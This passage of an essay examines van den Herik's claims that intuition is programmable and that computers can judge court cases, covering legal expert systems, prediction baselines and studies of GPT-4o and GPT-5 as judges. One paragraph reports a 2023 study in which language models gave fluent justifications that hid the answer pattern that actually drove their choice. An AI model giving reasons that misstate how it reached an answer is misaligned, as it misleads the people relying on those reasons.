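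The work by Schut and colleagues differs from van den Herik's plan in two ways. They could read every number in the network, which nobody can do with a grandmaster's brain. They also did not turn the concepts into explicit rules. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as they had learned the rest of their chess, and may have ended up with more tacit knowledge. A programmer would still have to do most of the work of writing one of these concepts as code.

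### What learned programs did instead

Van den Herik was right that computers would produce new pictures in the style of Van Gogh. Image generators now do it in seconds. A common type uses a neural network trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. During training, an algorithm adds random noise to a picture, the network predicts the added noise, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. After many millions of rounds, the network can start from pure noise and a written request and gradually remove the noise until a picture remains. Programmers don't specify what a Van Gogh brush stroke is or which of the painter's decisions were intuitive.

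Music generators also learn from recordings, and most listeners can no longer pick out the results. In November 2025 the streaming company Deezer published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, who heard three tracks and had to say which were entirely AI-generated. It reported that 97 per cent failed, meaning they got at least one track wrong. Someone tossing a coin for each track would get all three right about one time in eight, so the listeners did no better than chance.

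These programs keep a version of step 1, since they learn from a record of what people have made. They skip steps 2 and 3, and training replaces the programmer in step 4. Some image generators accept a small file of extra weights that resembles a "program block". Users can train the file on a few dozen pictures by one artist, and the generator then works in that artist's style. The file is separate and reusable, as van den Herik wanted, but nobody has identified an intuition in it, and reading its weights would not help a programmer to find one.

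Chess offers a more direct comparison because the recorded behaviour consists of decisions. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues presented Maia, a set of nine networks that each learned from 12 million online games between players of similar strength. The networks predicted the move a person would make without any search, and the best of them were right a little over half the time. Maia learns people's mistakes along with their good moves, so it avoids the problem with the "perfect" Van Gogh. It also learns intuitive and calculated moves together, with no labels to distinguish them.

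So these results did not come from the method van den Herik proposed. They support his claim only if "programmable" includes training a network, and even then a convincing picture or song is weak evidence of how the program made it. Maia and the searchless chess program are stronger evidence, since they make the kind of decision that De Groot's argument was about. Van den Herik could have adopted this broader claim in 2016. He mentions deep learning's successes in pattern recognition, but says it had no applications to intuition yet.

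### Fjelland's objection

The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland raised a more general objection in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). Like Dreyfus, he argues that much human knowledge is tacit, so nobody can state it or program it. He recognises that deep learning may seem to make this argument obsolete, since a network can learn what nobody has stated, so his main argument is that computers are not in the world. People learn what things mean by having a body, growing up in a culture and acting among other people, and Fjelland thinks a machine without such a life cannot acquire human-like intelligence.

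The argument about tacit knowledge is a serious problem for step 4, which requires a programmer to state the considerations, but not for learned programs. The argument about life in the world does apply to learned programs, but it is weakest for chess, where the rules and the position contain everything that decides the game. AlphaZero did not need life experience to play chess well. Fjelland's argument is stronger where a judgment depends on knowing how people live, though language models have learned far more about that from text than he expected.

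In 2021, Van den Herik came close to conceding the point about tacit knowledge. In *Interview with Jaap van den Herik, Founding Father of the BNVKI* (the AI association of the Benelux countries), Rijcken asked him how computers would learn to take individual circumstances into account in legal cases, and whether defining the relevant characteristics in advance would lose the tacit ones. Van den Herik agreed that it would. He still expected early research to work that way and was sure that investigators would catch up, perhaps with the help of computers, but he gave no method for recovering the tacit characteristics.

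Van den Herik still held that intuition is programmable. But he told Rijcken only that he did "not exclude" computers handling ethics, intuition and creativity by the end of the century, which is much weaker than "undeniable". Rijcken brought up Fjelland's paper in a question about general AI, not intuition. Van den Herik replied that the paper "has many truths and might be true", but did not say which of its arguments he accepted. He believed that there would be AI judges anyway.

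## Whether computers can judge court cases

Van den Herik's only legal example in the 2016 lecture is a computer model for euthanasia decisions, which he discusses briefly. He made his case about judges in his Leiden inaugural lecture of 1991, his farewell lecture there in 2021, and his interview with Rijcken the same year.

Judges are still a good test of Van den Herik's claim about intuition. They must often decide what is "reasonable" or "suitable" when the written rules don't settle the question, and a judge may find it as hard to explain how he decided as a grandmaster does to explain how he chose a move. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in 1929 that he thought a case over, waited for a hunch and then looked for legal reasons to support it.

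### The 1991 lecture

Van den Herik thought it was a small step from asking whether computers can play chess to asking whether they can judge court cases. It was also an audacious step, and at first he kept the question to himself. Leiden expected new professors to give their inaugural lecture within a year, but he knew little law and negotiated a deadline of nearly three years. In his 2021 lecture, he recalls looking for books called "The Thinking of the Judge", like De Groot's book on the thinking of chess players, and finding surprisingly few.

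Van den Herik answered yes to the question in his title, "Can computers judge court cases?" The teaching slides *Kunnen computers rechtspreken?*, by his former doctoral student Bart Verheij, give the simplest argument for that answer: the law consists of fixed rules, judging means applying them, and computers apply rules well and consistently, so computers can judge well and consistently.

Van den Herik already knew in 1991 that this was too simple. Verheij's dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Van den Herik Test* (2007) lists four obstacles he named. Legal norms are vague, legal terms are open-textured, judges have to interpret the law, and someone has to keep the system up to date. "Open-textured" means that even a plain word has unclear limits. A ban on vehicles in a park covers cars, but may or may not cover roller skates or a wartime truck displayed as a memorial. Van den Herik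 later added two more obstacles, empathy and the fact that judges sometimes create law. He was no less confident, however, and in 1999 he turned the question into a statement in a chapter called *Computers kunnen rechtspreken* ("Computers can judge").

The 1991 lecture also contains a test, which Verheij named after Van den Herik. Under this test, a computer that gives flawless legal advice for three months is the judge, whatever anyone thinks of that. Flaws in legal advice are hard to check for, because two good lawyers can disagree about a contract without either having made a mistake. Establishing that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, by contrast, required no panel of experts. If "flawless" means that every lawyer agrees with the advice, no human judge would pass, but if it means only that the advice is defensible, many lawyers who are not judges would pass.

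The lecture's audience filled the hall and two extra rooms with a video link. Wim van der Poel, a pioneer of Dutch computing, called the title a great find. The law professors were less sure. Ferry Feldbrugge asked his neighbour Peter Kooijmans whom they had appointed, and Kooijmans replied that it would be fine, because he knew the man. The next day the story took up three-quarters of De Telegraaf's front page and a quarter of de Volkskrant's. The Max Euwe Centrum says that the lecture "caused some upset", and Rijcken says that the prediction seemed comical at the time. Most of these details come from van den Herik himself. He suspects that even some of his collaborators did not yet believe him.

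### De Wildt's study of "suitable work"

His first doctoral student in law, Jaap de Wildt, studied the problem of vague norms. Under the Dutch Unemployment Insurance Act, people who refuse "suitable work" can lose benefits, and judges have to decide which work is suitable. De Wildt asked whether this decision can be described as a function of the facts of the case, and whether general rules can be derived from past rulings.

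He analysed 104 rulings by the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for social security. He made detailed models of a job's pay and of the nature and level of the work, and a smaller model of geographical factors. Seven factors were statistically significant. A formula of this kind could, for example, give points against a job for a large drop in pay, for work far below the person's last post and for a long journey, and classify the job as unsuitable above a certain total. The evaluation function of a chess program works in much the same way, but it scores features such as pawns and exposed kings instead of the facts of a case.

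De Wildt's system reached the court's decision in 98 of the 104 cases, or 94 per cent. Van den Herik calls this very satisfying for a first study. But he mentions no separate test cases, so the figure seems to show how well the system fits the rulings it was built from, and the system may do worse on new ones. Seven yes-or-no factors can combine in 128 ways, more than the 104 rulings. A table of past outcomes could therefore score very highly and still be useless for a combination not in the table. A formula with a few weights is less prone to this problem, but the usual safeguard is to build the system on some of the rulings and test it on the rest.

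The score also needs a baseline. If the court had found the work suitable in 80 of the 104 cases, a program that always answered "suitable" would have scored 77 per cent. Van den Herik does not give the actual split.

Even so, De Wildt came close to carrying out the four-step proposal of 2016 in 1993. He extracted considerations from a record of decisions and put them into a program. His task was easier than it would be with chess players, because judges publish their reasons. His result suggests that a few explicit factors can reproduce most decisions under one vague norm, but it does not show that he captured anything the judges could not have put into words themselves.

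### Quast and Hamburg

Jeanette Quast (1996) asked whether a description of how judges apply one vague norm could also be used for others. If so, programmers would not have to start again with every vague word in the law. Her program, LEIDRAAD, had separate modules for selecting the points in dispute, reasoning about them and explaining the result. Van den Herik calls it an unrecognised breakthrough, but reports no success rate for it.

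Fred Hamburg (2005) wrote the thesis on euthanasia that van den Herik mentions in 2016. He asked whether a knowledge system could hold all the quality-of-life considerations that arise when doctors decide on euthanasia for adults. His model used case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up similar past cases, adapts their solution to the new one and stores the result. He wanted to show that existing decisions were inconsistent, and he argued that two Dutch Supreme Court rulings contradict each other. In the Chabot case of 1994, the court accepted that unbearable suffering need not have a physical cause. In the Brongersma case of 2002, which concerned an old man who was tired of life, it required a medically recognised physical or mental condition.

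A lawyer could reconcile the two rulings, since Chabot's patient had a psychiatric diagnosis and Brongersma did not. The rulings conflict only if that difference doesn't matter, and this has to be settled before a program that compares cases can classify them as similar. Hamburg wanted computer decisions to play an important role. Van den Herik thought the big question was how far society would accept that.

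### What van den Herik predicted in 2021

He told Rijcken that computers will perform simple and complex legal tasks at least as well as people "in the foreseeable future". He would not predict whether they will replace judges, because society and government decide that. His position is a retreat from the 1991 test, under which a machine counted as a judge if its advice was good enough, whatever anyone thought. A year earlier he had also urged caution, saying that computers can give good judgments by searching rulings in comparable cases but that a vigilant human eye is still needed (Leiden University, *Jaap van den Herik in Universiteit van Vlaanderen podcast on computers*, 2020).

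Van den Herik had seen how much acceptance matters. His doctoral student Henriëtte Nakad had been working at Utrecht on eCourt, a private online service that ruled on disputes. An argument there over whether anyone could do a doctorate on the subject became so heated that she moved to Leiden. By then, he says, the discussion was about whether people wanted such a thing and no longer about academic or technical questions. His last advice to her was to take "eCourt" out of the title of her thesis.

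Van den Herik refused to predict replacement, but he put AI judges "some eighty years" away, around 2100. This fits with his "foreseeable future" only if most of the delay comes from something other than ordinary legal tasks. He thought computer scientists would have no problem with creativity and could program intuition, but he called ethics "the real issue" because it differs between cultures. He believed that programmers could formalize any legal system, with added conditions to express the human measure.

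He uses "the human measure" to mean that whoever carries out the law takes individual circumstances into account within the legal framework. The phrase was common in Dutch politics at the time. The tax authorities had demanded that thousands of parents repay their childcare benefits in full, often over small errors, and the government had resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Predicting a ruling and justifying it

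Some people hope that programs that predict rulings will help to clear the backlog at the European Court of Human Rights, which at one point had reached 16,000 cases, as the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt told Radboud University. Prakken (2018), a professor of law and computing, quotes a bolder newspaper prediction, an October 2016 headline that computers would be judging cases by 2030.

But a program can predict rulings without knowing any law. In *A Second Coffeehouse Conversation on the Van den Herik Test* (2021), Verheij checked 23 of the human rights court's decisions from February 2021. An AI system that had been in the news got 14 of them right, or 61 per cent. Always guessing that the state had violated someone's rights would have got 18 right, or 78 per cent. One month is too little to rank the two methods, but it shows that a prediction can usually be correct without resting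 on any reason that a court could give. The law requires reasons, and Prakken and his colleague Floris Bex argued in 2021 that a bare prediction is of little use to a judge deciding an individual case.

Past rulings are also an incomplete guide to new ones, because a court sometimes changes the law. In the first dialogue, one of Verheij's characters reasonably replies that people cannot predict landmark rulings either, so it is fairer to ask whether a machine could decide such a case acceptably. Van den Herik said that programs would handle unfamiliar problems by analogy and by measuring how far a new case is from old ones. He claimed only that this could be enough for some of these problems.

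Written programs can give reasons, as Quast's was designed to do. Language models now write fluent ones, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A and justify it with arguments that never mentioned the pattern. Hutcheson's hunches suggest that a human judge's reasons can have the same weakness. A court of appeal can still examine whether the written reasons support the decision, whether a person or a program wrote them, so this objection is less serious for language models than for programs that only predict.

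### Bias and unlisted circumstances

Rijcken suggested to van den Herik that a program trained on the decisions of biased people will be biased too. Van den Herik barely addressed this point, calling it an "excellent and vital question" and saying that research on it deserved enough energy and money.

Van den Herik could have said more, because some of his students' work was about unfairness among human judges. Eduard Oskamp built a sentencing database for his 1998 thesis, partly in response to two almost identical cases that had ended quite differently. In both, a grossly negligent driver had killed two children. Training on many rulings can help with this kind of unfairness. If judges give similar offenders between six and eighteen months, a program that learns the average will give all of them about twelve. But if nearly every judge shares a prejudice and adds two months for offenders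 from a certain group, the program will learn to add them too.

Rijcken also objected that nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that might matter. Van den Herik answered that people cannot learn every unique case beforehand either. He said that both people and machines will miss some circumstances, and he assumed that the approximation would be good enough for the human measure. The benefits scandal gives him some support, because the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such cases, upheld the harsh repayment rule for years and acknowledged in 2021 that it had done so for too long.

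Still, a human judge can notice a relevant fact that nobody had listed, while a system like De Wildt's considers only the factors it was given. Language models have weakened this objection, since they read the whole file and can respond to a circumstance that no programmer foresaw, though they may not give it the right weight.

### Judges rarely learn whether they were right

A further difficulty, which Rijcken did not raise, is the quality of judges' intuition. In a 2009 article, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, although Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition and Klein for admiring the intuition of firefighters. The expert's surroundings must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with clear and quick feedback.

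Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and a player who misjudges a position usually finds out within the hour. A judge who believes the wrong witness may never find out. If a higher court overturns his ruling, he learns only that other judges disagree. A judge's confidence in his hunches is therefore weak evidence, by Kahneman and Klein's standard, that they are good.

This makes van den Herik's step from chess to law larger than he thought. AlphaZero could improve on human play because the rules of chess determine who has won. In law, a program has to learn mostly from judges' rulings, so it can get very good at agreeing with judges without its own rulings becoming any more just. The difficulty is smaller for questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a deadline has passed or whether a released prisoner will offend again.

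### Language models as judges

For a long time, few results supported van den Herik's forecast. The science journalist Arnout Jaspers, in *Rechtspraak liever kunstmatige intelligentie dan het willekeurige maatwerk van menselijke rechters* ("Justice: better artificial intelligence than the arbitrary tailoring of human judges"), favours AI in court but admits that the field has produced little. His examples are modest. Computers already calculate maintenance payments and damages, and a judge may depart from the figure but must explain why.

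In 2025 the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant and hardly at all by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and hardly responded to sympathy, as law students had done, and Posner and Saran could not prompt it to behave like the judges.

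*Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 follow-up, tested GPT-5 on a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time.

These results are good evidence for van den Herik's prediction about legal tasks, only five years after he made it. Sympathetic details didn't sway GPT-4o's decisions, but this doesn't show that it lacks the human measure, because the details were legally irrelevant and van den Herik's definition covers only circumstances that count within the legal framework. The experiments left out much of a judge's work, such as questioning witnesses and deciding which version of the facts to believe, and each used variations on a single case. Still, eighty years now looks far too long as an estimate of when computers will be able to judge.

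Whether computers are allowed to judge cases is a separate question. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing, and a human arbitrator reviews each decision before issuing it. For courts, the EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Suppliers of such systems must examine their training data for bias and make human oversight possible, and people seriously affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation.

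The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that a human must still make the final decision. A preamble is not binding in itself, and the Act's list of banned uses does not mention AI judges. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.
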